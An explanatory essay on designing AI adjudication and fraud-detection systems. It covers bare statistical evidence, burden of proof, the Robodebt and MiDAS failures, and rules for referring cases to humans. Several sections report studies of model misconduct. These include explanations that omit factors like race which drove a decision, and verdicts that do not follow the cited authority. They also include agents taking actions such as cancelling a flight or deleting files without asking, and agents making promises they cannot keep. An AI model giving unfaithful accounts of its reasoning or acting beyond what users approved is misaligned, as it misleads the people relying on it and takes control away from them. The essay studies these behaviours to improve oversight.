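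Their argument covers only extreme probabilities. If a match made it 95% probable that a suspect was the source, they would not count the match as individualised evidence, because a coincidental match would be unremarkable.

### Would the estimate have been different?

A designer can turn this debate into a test of the AI's inputs by first separating traces of the customer's own conduct, such as charges to stolen cards, from features the customer shares with a group, such as a country or reseller. Some inputs are hard to classify. Customers choose their reseller, but that choice isn't fraud. Past alerts may reflect how closely staff watched an account, and a hacker may have made the suspicious payments. It is safer to treat a doubtful input as a group feature until someone can explain how the customer's fraud would have produced it.

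The designer then asks whether the verdict would have been different if the customer had acted honestly. A tiny change in the estimate isn't enough. Chiao points out that even the statistic in Prisoners depends slightly on each person, because it would have been 98 out of 100 if one attacker had held back. Similarly, if one of the reseller's fraudsters had been honest, the group's fraud rate would have been 94%, which is still above a threshold of 0.9, so the verdict would have been the same.

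The designer can find out by replacing the customer's payments with those of a typical honest customer and running the AI again. In a separate run, the designer can keep the real payments but replace the group features with ordinary ones. The table shows invented results for three accounts. Fraudsters outnumber innocent people by 515 to 485, so the odds of fraud start at about 1.06 to 1. The example assumes that honest-looking payments have a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and that the inputs are independent given whether the customer is a fraudster.

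| Source of the estimate | Estimate | With honest-looking payments | With an ordinary reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account's own transactions (likelihood ratio 18) | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| The reseller (18) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.515 |
| Transactions (3) and a different reseller (6) | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the platform has evidence about the individual in the first case, because an honest customer would have kept the account whichever reseller they chose. The second case fails the test, so the platform should look for individual evidence, such as an invoice, before closing the account.

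The mixed case, in which either honest payments or a different reseller would have kept the account open, is harder. A cautious platform could close an account only if the estimate exceeds 0.9 both with and without the group features. This would leave the account open for now, although 95% of such customers are fraudsters, so the platform should investigate further. Under this rule, group features could help customers but could never be enough on their own to close an account. Jorgensen warns that in criminal justice, this kind of one-sided leniency favours people without markers of disadvantage and leaves the remaining burdens on those with less political power to object.

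Deleting the reseller from the data may not remove its influence. If the reseller's customers mostly use one type of phone, the AI can use phone type as a substitute for the reseller. The designer should therefore change related features together.

The first account passes this test, but its evidence may still fall short by the reasoning of Schmidt and colleagues, because an innocent explanation that applies to 5 customers in 100 would not be much of a coincidence. That standard is demanding, since Holm reports that people generally accept a guilty verdict based on an eyewitness who is right 95% of the time. The platform can partly address Schmidt and colleagues' concern by checking for common innocent explanations, such as a seasonal sale, before it closes the account.

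### What language models draw on

A language model that reads a whole case file has no list of separate inputs to sort, so the operator has to edit the file and see which edits change the verdict. *Judge AI* (2026) used this method on an appeal against a conviction, varying the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. OpenAI's GPT generally followed the precedent, and making the defendant more or less sympathetic had little effect on its decisions. Human judges given the same task often went against the precedent.

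Other details do affect models. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5 mini, who was to blame in written accounts of personal conflicts, and changed only the genders. In one case, three of the models switched from clearing the writer to blaming the writer when the other person was changed to a woman. Repeated runs agreed with the majority verdict at least 90% of the time on average, so random variation is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

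The order in which a model reads the file may also affect its verdict, because the simulated jurors in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* kept their early verdicts about 70% to 80% of the time. An operator should check whether a customer's explanation has more effect when the model reads it before the accusation.

A model's stated reasons can leave out factors that influenced its decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations do help people predict their behaviour, but in one exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed the person's race from white to Black and marital status from never married to divorced, the model reversed its prediction, although its explanation had mentioned neither. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) offers a way to search for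 factors that significantly change a model's hiring, loan and university admission decisions but don't appear in its reasoning.

Legal citations can mislead in the same way. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, told seven open-weight models to name the legal authority for their verdicts, then replaced that authority with an unrelated one. The models usually named the right authority, but on European human rights and U.S. Supreme Court cases their verdicts changed only 30% to 77% of the time after the swap. Each comparison used only about 30 cases per model, and two different laws can properly lead to the same verdict. On another task, at most 22% of answers changed, but the researchers replaced only the name of a precedent and kept the surrounding text, so a good reader might also have given the same answer.

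### Do models share the reluctance over bare statistics?

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, come close to testing this. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate whether a man or a woman was the pilot in a two-person airline crew, and both models used the fact that most pilots are men. The models then rated someone who said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had also performed surgery. On scales from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness, people's median ratings were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1.

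Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the models' low ratings for accuracy may have been consistent with their other answers. In a related experiment, the same models almost always answered that no nurses perform surgery. If no nurses do, anyone who has performed surgery must be the doctor, and the person's gender adds no information. The models may also have been reacting to a gender stereotype rather than to statistics in general. Both models are now old, and neither had to reach a verdict.

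An operator can test its own model more directly with a version of Wells's bus experiment. It writes two fraud files that both support a probability of 0.95, one based on the account's transactions and the other on its reseller, and asks the model for a probability and a verdict on each. If the probabilities match but the model reaches a fraud verdict only on the first file, it is probably treating bare statistics differently from evidence about the individual. If it reaches a fraud verdict on both, the platform has to enforce any rule against bare statistics in its own code.

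## Assign the burden of proof and the default outcome

A platform that refuses to act on bare statistics will suspect some account holders of fraud without having enough evidence to close their accounts. Those accounts must still be open, frozen or closed while their cases are undecided, so the designer has to choose who loses when neither side proves its case.

If the standard of proof is 0.75, moving the burden from the platform to the account holders lowers the fraud probability needed for closure from 0.75 to 0.25. By the cost formula, a threshold of 0.75 implies that a wrongful closure is three times as bad as a missed fraudster, and 0.25 implies that it is a third as bad. A designer who moves the burden therefore changes the cost ratio by a factor of nine, perhaps without considering costs.

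### Reasons for putting the burden on one side

Usually, whoever wants a change has to prove their case, so a platform that wants to close an account bears the burden of proof. This rule is less helpful when a customer disputes a card charge. The customer wants money back, but the charge took that money from the customer's balance, so either side could be seen as asking for a change. The rule needs a reason to protect the existing position, such as a trader's dependence on an open account. A platform that froze the account this morning has no such reason for protecting the freeze.

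The relative harm of the two errors is a better guide to who should bear the burden of proof than how often each party is wrong. A calibrated estimate already takes that base rate into account, so a designer who also used it to assign the burden would count it twice. A false finding of fraud can end a business, so the accuser should have to prove fraud. In a dispute over a $60 charge, either error costs about $60, so relative harm favours neither side.

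Access to records also matters, largely because the burden of proof affects which records people keep. Suppose 100 customers each dispute a $60 charge, and half of them made the payment. The company's login records would show which ones did. Without those records, the probability is 0.5 in every case, and the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

| Who has to prove their case | Refunds if the company keeps and shares its records | Refunds if it deletes them |
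|---|---|---|
| The customer | $3,000 | $0 |
| The company | $3,000 | $6,000 |

Deleting the evidence saves the company $3,000 if the customers bear the burden of proof and costs it $3,000 if the company does. But customers can hide evidence too, such as a message showing that they lent the card to a relative, and they have little reason to volunteer it when the company bears the burden.

Access to records can't by itself determine who bears the burden of proof. Plaintiffs often have to prove what a defendant did and intended, though the defendant knows far more about both. A better solution is to give each side a separate duty to produce the records it holds, and to assign the burden of proof on other grounds.

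### How two versions of one model assigned the burden

If the operator doesn't specify the burden precisely, a language model has to fill in the missing details, and an update can change how it does so. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports an experiment with disputes from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Customers complain about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges, and Lemon sends some of these claims to Kleros, which assigns them to randomly selected panels of crowdsourced jurors. The experimenters gave AI models 99 of these cases and the decision rules that the human jurors had followed.

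| Model | Wins for the consumer | Wins for Lemon |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

The two versions of Claude agreed on 88 cases, or 89%, but ten of the 11 changes favoured Lemon, and consumers lost almost two-thirds of their wins. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The article does not report how often the same version reaches a different verdict when it decides a case twice, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation.

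The models' written reasons suggest that most were not. Opus 4.8 applied the burden of proof more strictly and consistently, requiring claimants to prove their case from the documents they had submitted. It also read ambiguous contract terms in Lemon's favour, which is a separate legal choice. Courts in many countries do the opposite and read an unclear term against the company that wrote it.

A customer disputed a payment of about $60 to an online processor. The card had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no authentication evidence linking the customer to the charge. Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer, citing a strong initial case of fraud. Opus 4.8 also judged Lemon's defence weak, but still placed the burden of proof on the customer. It judged a charge to a legitimate processor more consistent with a data breach at another company than with a proven failure by Lemon.

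This last step changes the question. If thieves stole the card details from another company, the customer still didn't make the payment. Suppose the probabilities were as follows.

| Explanation | Probability |
|---|---|
| The customer made the payment | 0.2 |
| Thieves stole the card details from another company | 0.6 |
| Lemon's own security failed | 0.2 |

If Lemon owes a refund for any payment the customer did not authorise, the customer wins at a probability of 0.8. If Lemon owes a refund only when its own security failed, the customer loses at 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, both results stay the same whichever side bears the burden. An instruction that "the customer bears the burden of proof" would therefore not have settled this case, because the operator also has to specify what the customer must prove.

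Nobody knows which of the 99 disputes the models decided correctly. Opus 4.7 came closer than ChatGPT to the human jurors' results, but those results are a doubtful measure of correctness. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) questions Kleros's assumption that its voters will generally coordinate on the correct or fair solution, because people often disagree about what is fair, and that disagreement may be what divides the parties. The founder of Kleros, its research director and a member of its supervisory board wrote the article on these tests, and their service competes with AI arbitrators. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested.

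None of this weakens the narrower finding that an update can shift verdicts towards one side while the instructions stay the same. An operator can check for this by running each new version on the same old cases and counting how many verdicts change in each direction. The paper also recommends that the parties be told which model and version decided their case and be able to object to it, since a company has a strong incentive to specify a model that tends to rule in its favour. A panel of several models would reduce the effect of one model's leaning, but would not help if all of them put the burden of proof on the customer.

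### When 0.8 rests on a thin file

A burden of proof determines who loses on the available evidence, which may be only a small part of the evidence that exists. The legal scholar Dale Nance distinguishes how strongly a body of evidence favours one side from how much of the relevant evidence it contains, which he calls its Keynesian weight, after the economist John Maynard Keynes. A probability of 0.8 expresses only how strongly the evidence favours one side.

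Suppose the platform's AI gives a fraud probability of 0.8 to two groups of 100 accounts. Investigators have made every reasonable check on the first group but haven't opened the login records for the second. Those records will point to the holder's own device in 80 cases, raising the probability to 0.95, and to an unfamiliar device in the other 20, lowering it to 0.2. The table shows what happens to the second group's thin files at a threshold of 0.75, if a false finding is three times as bad as a missed one.

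| Thin files | Accounts closed | False findings | Missed findings | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide now | 100 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Read the login records first | 80 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The 0.8 estimate is equally well calibrated for both groups, and closing all the accounts now would produce about 20 false findings in each. In the group with thin files, though, the platform could avoid 16 of those 20 by reading the records first. If a missed fraudster costs $100, reading the records is worth up to $44 per account.

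In Nance's theory of the burden of proof, summarised in *Tenacity of Belief* (2016), the court first makes sure that the evidence is reasonably complete, meaning that it includes what a conscientious investigation would be expected to turn up (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The judge or jury then compares the evidence with a threshold based on the harms and benefits of right and wrong verdicts, and ordinarily doesn't consider completeness again. Software can follow the same order by checking whether the file contains the records that this type of case normally needs, and requesting any that are missing, before it applies the threshold.

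Some legal probabilists would instead lower the probability of guilt or liability when the evidence is incomplete or one-sided. This is simpler because it needs only one number, but that number is no longer calibrated, and the adjustment always helps the accused, even when the accused is hiding the evidence. If the platform cut a fraud estimate from 0.8 to 0.7 whenever evidence was missing, a fraudster could keep an account by refusing to send an invoice.

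Nance also rejects the idea that a verdict needs a belief that is hard to shake. He argues that this tenacity adds nothing once the decision-maker has considered the strength and completeness of the evidence. Designers of AI judges should be wary of it, because a language model that gives the same verdict ten times, or sticks to it when challenged, may be relying on the same scant evidence each time.

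A completeness check can't help when no further evidence exists, and the last few records may not be worth obtaining. In either case, the platform has to decide with the evidence it has, and the burden of proof determines the result.

### Drawing an inference from missing records

Evidence may also be missing because one side has withheld it, a problem Nance (1998) discusses in *Evidential Completeness and the Burden of Proof*. Under the best evidence principle, each side must produce the best evidence available to it. Nance adds that a party generally need not produce something the opponent can reasonably obtain, with special qualifications for criminal cases. A payment platform can hardly use this exception to withhold its own login records, because customers have no other way to get them.

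If a party withholds such a record, the decision-maker may conclude that it would have hurt that party's case. This is called an adverse inference, and its strength is a likelihood ratio like any other. Take a disputed charge that stands at 0.5, and suppose the company fails to produce authentication records in 90% of cases where the customer didn't authorise the payment but only 30% of cases where the customer did. The missing records then have a likelihood ratio of

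0.9 / 0.3 = 3

in the customer's favour, which raises the probability that the payment was unauthorised to 0.75.

The inference from missing records depends on why they are missing. If the company deletes all login records after 90 days and the charge is older than that, the records are equally likely to be missing whether or not the customer authorised the charge, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and their absence proves nothing. But a company that knows this could profit by deleting records sooner. The operator can prevent this with a fixed rule that a company loses on a point if it had a duty to keep the relevant record and cannot produce it. Some customers who did authorise their payments will then get refunds. The system should log these results as penalties for poor record-keeping, because a model later trained on them as findings of fact would overestimate how often customers tell the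 truth.

A system that counts an accused person's weak evidence of innocence as a sign of guilt gets the direction of the evidence wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a rumour that a defendant spent the night of the crime in a bar. The rumour is poor evidence that he was there, but that does not make it good evidence that he wasn't. On the platform, suppose an account with a fraud probability of 0.6 belongs to someone who sends a blurred receipt, and honest customers are 1.2 times as likely as fraudsters to send one. The receipt lowers the probability of fraud slightly, to about 0.56.

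### Robodebt

In the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government put the burden of proof on the people it accused of owing money. The scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 and looked for people who had been overpaid social security benefits. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2026) describes how the system spread a person's income from tax records evenly over a period and compared the resulting fortnightly figure with what the person had reported. If the two differed, the person had to explain why. If they did not do so adequately, the scheme treated them as owing a debt.

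Averaging gives the wrong answer for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a casual worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the rest. The worker truthfully reports no income while on benefits, but the system averages the earnings over the whole year and counts A$500 of undeclared income in each of those 13 fortnights. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judge said that ministers and senior officials should have seen this problem, because many people on benefits do casual, part-time or intermittent work.

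The scheme also put the burden on the side with less access to the evidence. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, people often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, although the department had the power to compel their production. The organisation concludes that this effectively reversed the onus of proof.

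The government admitted that debts based only on averaging had no proper legal basis. It had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or around A$4,070 each on average, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It kept using averaging despite legal advice that this was unlawful and many tribunal decisions rejecting it. The court approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021, on top of refunds. In June 2026, the court replaced this with a settlement that provides A$475 million in compensation.

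Robodebt did not estimate the probability that anyone owed money, so it had none to calibrate. A modern AI could have given many of these debts a low probability, but that would not have helped if the rules still required everyone who failed to explain a discrepancy to pay.

### MiDAS

Michigan made a similar mistake with a more serious accusation. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to find people who had obtained benefits by fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* explains the procedure. If an employer reported a worker's wages only by the quarter, MiDAS divided them equally among the 13 weeks. If the result suggested that someone had earned wages while receiving benefits, the system sent a questionnaire.

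People who received messages online had 10 days to answer, and those who used the post had 14. If they didn't reply in time, MiDAS found by default that they had deliberately misled the agency. It also found intentional fraud if they replied and chose "I needed the money" when the form asked why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, even if they had denied giving false information on purpose. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. The state could collect by seizing tax refunds and garnishing wages.

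Failing to answer a questionnaire would have been weak evidence of fraud even in a well-run system. MiDAS looked back over six years, so many questionnaires went to people who no longer received benefits and had little reason to check their online accounts. The emails didn't mention possible fraud, and MiDAS kept mailing letters to addresses from which earlier letters had been returned. Suppose a flagged person has a 0.2 probability of fraud, and that 70% of fraudsters but only 10% of honest people ignore a questionnaire they have seen. If everyone sees it, silence has a likelihood ratio of 7 and raises the probability of fraud to about 0.64. If 60% of both groups never see it, the ratio is about 1.4 and the probability rises only to about 0.26. MiDAS entered a finding of fraud in both cases.

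*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results of the agency's later review of cases in which people had not appealed.

| How the agency had reached its finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
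| All | 62,784 | About 70% |

Reports often give a higher figure of 93%, which comes from an early review of some of the cases, covered in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The final figures are more reliable, though they depend on how the agency defined a computer decision. The agency told the federal court that only about 14.8% of the findings might have been "auto-adjudicated" in the sense used by people who had sued over the system.

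A reversal doesn't necessarily mean the person was owed the money. The agency said that most of the people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The law required intent for a finding of fraud, and MiDAS had no way to determine it.

Some verdicts changed because the default outcome changed. By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 6,872 of the fraud cases that involved staff. Its report *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of these reversals to the averaging of wages. The reviewers cleared a person whose wages had been averaged unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often failed to do. The original system had treated the same gap in the records as proof of fraud. The reviewers also overturned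 every finding that depended on a failure to answer. The reversal rate therefore measures how many accusations the agency could not prove, and the people cleared probably include some who did commit fraud.

Appeals had exposed only a small part of the problem, resolving 4,955 fraud cases, or about 7% of them. In a later lawsuit, an appeals court ruled that two supervisors were immune from the remaining claims because no clearly established law prohibited the procedures (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices had violated the right to due process.

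### What to write into the rules

The operator should write down a separate burden of proof for each kind of dispute, since one rule will not suit both an accusation of fraud and a request for a refund. The payment platform might use the following rules.

| Dispute | What has to be proved, and by whom | What the other side must supply | Result if nobody proves anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform suspects fraud | The platform must prove that the holder committed it | An invoice or explanation, if the platform asks | The account stays open |
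| The holder blames a hacker | The platform must prove that the holder made the payments | Some sign of a hacker, such as a login alert | The account stays open |
| A customer disputes a charge | The platform must prove that the customer authorised it | A statement of what happened and who else could use the card | The customer gets a refund |
| A buyer reports a missing parcel | The seller must prove that it arrived | A prompt complaint | The buyer gets a refund |

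The last two rules will attract some false claims, but they are still reasonable because the platform can keep authentication records and the seller can pay for tracked delivery, while an honest customer has little way to prove that something didn't happen. If false claims become common, the operator could require more evidence from people who complain repeatedly before dropping the rules for everyone.

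The rules also need to cover cases where the person doesn't respond. The system should first confirm that its message arrived, and try another channel if it did not. If the person still doesn't answer, the system should decide the case on the evidence it has, giving the silence no more weight than its likelihood ratio supports. Michigan adopted several such safeguards. In Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency committed to making all reasonable attempts to contact people, sending fraud findings by post as well as email, and getting wage records it could match to particular weeks.

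A default also applies during a dispute. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that, unless the law expressly allows it, officials should not start or continue recovering a debt while it is under review or in dispute. It also recommended that governments make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. For the platform, freezing an account during an investigation is the equivalent of recovering a disputed debt. A trader whose account stays frozen for six months may lose the business even if the platform never proves anything, so the rules should end the freeze automatically on a set date unless the platform has proved fraud by then.

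## Decide when a person should take the case

A burden of proof determines the verdict when the evidence leaves a case open, but the platform can instead pass some of these cases to a person, which engineers call referral, escalation or deferral. Human review takes time and money, so the platform needs a rule for choosing which cases are worth reviewing.

### Two thresholds instead of one

As before, closing an account has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and leaving it open costs p × M. Let c be the cost of a review, and suppose for now that reviewers always discover the truth. Referral is the cheapest option when c is below both of the other costs, which gives

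c / M < p < 1 − c / F

If a false finding carries a loss of 9, a missed one a loss of 1 and a review a loss of 0.5, the platform should refer every case with a probability between 0.5 and about 0.94 to a person. It leaves the account open below that range and closes it above.

| Estimated probability | Accounts | Best automatic verdict | Cost of that verdict | Cost of reviewing all | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
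| 0.2 | 400 | Leave open | 80 | 200 | Leave open |
| 0.6 | 300 | Leave open | 180 | 150 | Refer |
| 0.8 | 200 | Leave open | 160 | 100 | Refer |
| 0.95 | 100 | Close | 45 | 50 | Close |

Referral lowers the total cost from 465, with the single threshold of 0.9, to 375, though people now have to look at half of the cases. Casey and Niblett found it hard to say where the cutoffs should go when a court automates only its easy cases, but here the costs determine them.

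With these costs, a review is worth most at a probability of 0.9, where closing the account and leaving it open both have an expected cost of 0.9. If a review costs more than that, the platform should never refer a case. Many designers would refer the cases near 0.5 because the AI is least sure about them. That is a mistake here, since leaving the account open at 0.5 has an expected cost of 0.5, so a review saves nothing.

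### When reviewers make mistakes

Now suppose reviewers reach the wrong answer with probability e, whether the account holder is guilty or innocent. A referral then costs

c + e × [(1 − p) × F + p × M]

and the range worth referring shrinks.

| Reviewers' error rate | Range worth referring | Total cost | Total cost if the platform keeps the original range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 to 0.94 | 375 | 375 |
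| 2% | 0.59 to 0.94 | 411 | 411 |
| 5% | 0.68 to 0.94 | 431 | 464 |
| 10% | 0.78 to 0.93 | 457 | 553 |
| 15% | 0.84 to 0.92 | 465 | 642 |

A reviewer error rate of 5% removes almost all of the gain if the platform doesn't adjust the range. At 15%, none of its four groups is worth referring. Low error rates are also hard to reach on these cases, because a reviewer who only rereads the file has the same evidence that left the AI at 0.8. Reviewers need to be able to get new evidence, for example by phoning the customer or asking a bank for records.

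### Do language models refer the right cases?

Some operators let the model decide when to ask a person for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested how eight language models make that choice. They treat both kinds of error as equally costly, so the rule needs only one threshold. The model should act if its chance of being right is above 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%.

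The models predicted recorded human choices, such as whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a comment toxic and which of two films a viewer preferred. A prediction counted as correct if it matched what people had done, which may not have been the right decision. Each case came with a note on how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that kind. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a human. By varying the accuracy in the note, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the point at which each model switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting.

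| Model | Accuracy at which it switches to acting |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A figure over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would refer more than half of its cases even if it were always right. The line is a rough summary, since several models' referral rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose, but the differences between models are too large to ignore. An operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would go from a system that refers most cases to one that acts even when it is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted where it would switch from referring cases to acting on them.

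The models also misjudged their own accuracy. The researchers removed the note and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. By that estimate, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The estimate assumes that a model treats its own confidence the same way as an accuracy figure in a prompt, which may not be true. GPT-5-mini's estimated confidence averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxic-comment condition.

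The researchers then tried to correct the behaviour by telling two of the models that a wrong answer carries four times the loss of escalating, letting them reason longer, or doing both. The table gives the share of cases in which the model chose the option with the lower loss.

| Model | Neither | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
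| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to take the accuracy from the note, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of a review. The model then made the right choice almost every time, including on film preferences, which it had not seen in training.

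The fine-tuned model did arithmetic that a line of ordinary code could do. When the note giving the accuracy was missing, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. At a cost ratio of 4, it then made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time. This kind of training will not give operators a tested probability if they lack one.

### Does a model act on its own confidence?

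*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model comes to withhold an answer. The four-phase experiment used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on obscure facts.

In the first phase, the models had to answer, and the researchers measured the confidence behind each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the options. In the second, the models could abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would skip far better than their difficulty or subject. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Abstaining this often raised its accuracy on the questions it answered only modestly, from 63.7% to 69.1%.

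The third phase tested whether confidence causes the model to answer or abstain. In Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, the researchers identified a pattern of internal activity that separated high-confidence questions from low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted it while the model was running. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and on 7.0% when they raised it. This is strong evidence that something like confidence drives the behaviour. However, the researchers defined the pattern by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so part of the intervention may have acted directly on the tendency to abstain.

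In the fourth phase, the researchers told each model to answer only if its confidence was above a stated threshold, and otherwise to ask an all-knowing model for advice. All four models responded to the instruction, but not in the right proportion. If a model followed it exactly, 10 extra points of confidence would offset a threshold 10 points higher. In Gemma they offset only 6.6 points, so it gave its confidence too little weight. GPT-4o gave its confidence too much weight (18 points) but was also very cautious overall. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%.

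Gemma's result also depends on the prompt's wording. With the first prompt, Gemma rarely abstained at thresholds below 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. A platform that writes "refer the case if you are less than 90% sure" into a prompt therefore can't assume that the model will use 90% as its threshold.

### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and most of the models in the two studies are small or old. Later tests suggest that asking at the right time is still hard, though the newest results are more encouraging.

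*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, such as a missing parameter or a failed tool, that made it right to act in one and wrong in the other. An agent that always acted or always refused would get no pair right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. A model's ability to do the tasks was a poor predictor of whether it stopped when it should.

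*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on everyday errands such as deleting files and sending messages. Three computer-science students decided when an agent should check with the user first. When most of them would not have gone ahead, GPT-5.6 Sol acted 54.8% of the time and Opus 4.8 40.3%. The students often disagreed, so these figures reflect differences in judgment more than mistakes.

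More worryingly, Pochampally found that every model asked less often when it had to carry out the task than when it only judged a proposed action. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. An operator who tests an agent with questions like "should you ask first?" will therefore overestimate how often it will ask when doing the task. But three of the models followed explicit written rules almost perfectly, which is another reason to spell out the referral rule.

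*Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of agents that promise things they cannot do, tested an even newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol. By its own grading, GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of its responses in one setting, compared with 45.9% for the open-weight models, and it usually deferred openly or asked before acting.

### Steps that cannot be undone

An agent that works in steps must decide at each step whether to refer the case to a person, and the cost of an error changes along the way. Suppose an agent is 97% sure that a $1,000 invoice is genuine, and interrupting its user costs $5. Scheduling the payment for tomorrow has an expected loss of 0.03 × $20, or $0.60, if undoing it costs $20, so the agent should go ahead. Sending the money by an irreversible transfer has an expected loss of 0.03 × $1,000, or $30, so the agent should ask first. The agent needs to be only 75% sure before scheduling the payment,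 but 99.5% sure before sending it.

Models take some account of whether an action can be undone. In Pochampally's matched pairs, making an action irreversible cut the rate at which models acted by 17 to 63 percentage points, although some of the pairs also differed in other ways. But agents can still check too late. Liu and colleagues watched agents cancel a customer's flight, discover that no suitable replacement existed, and only then report the problem, leaving the customer with neither flight. An agent should finish all the checks that change nothing before it takes the first step that changes something, and the operator can enforce this by having the software block irreversible actions until someone approves them.

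Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out the best moment to hand over a task that is already under way. Shaikh's helper is a stronger model, but the formula works equally well for a person. At the last step, the agent should hand over if its chance of success is below

q − γ / L

where q is the chance that the helper gets it right, γ is the cost of the help and L is the cost of an error. If help costs a quarter as much as an error, the threshold is 0.75 with a perfect helper, the same as in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule, and 0.65 with a helper who is right 90% of the time.

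Handing over earlier in the task avoids the agent's remaining work, but another step may settle the doubt without a person's help. Shaikh proves that the best policy is still a threshold at every step, assuming each step gives independent evidence about whether the agent will succeed. He also shows that the loss from using estimated probabilities depends on how well calibrated they are, and argues that improving the estimates matters more than refining the rule.

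### Many agents and one person

A person who supervises several agents can't answer them all at once, so each question delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) proves that in this situation, no priority score that considers each task separately will always put the questions in the best order.

In their example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in old records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find the answer in the meantime and leave the person free for C.

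Wang and colleagues also found that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, since it can keep working while it waits. Asking few questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent is good. Their method for coordinating requests estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In simulations, it cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. The method assumes that the person's answers are always correct and that the system knows how likely each search is to succeed.

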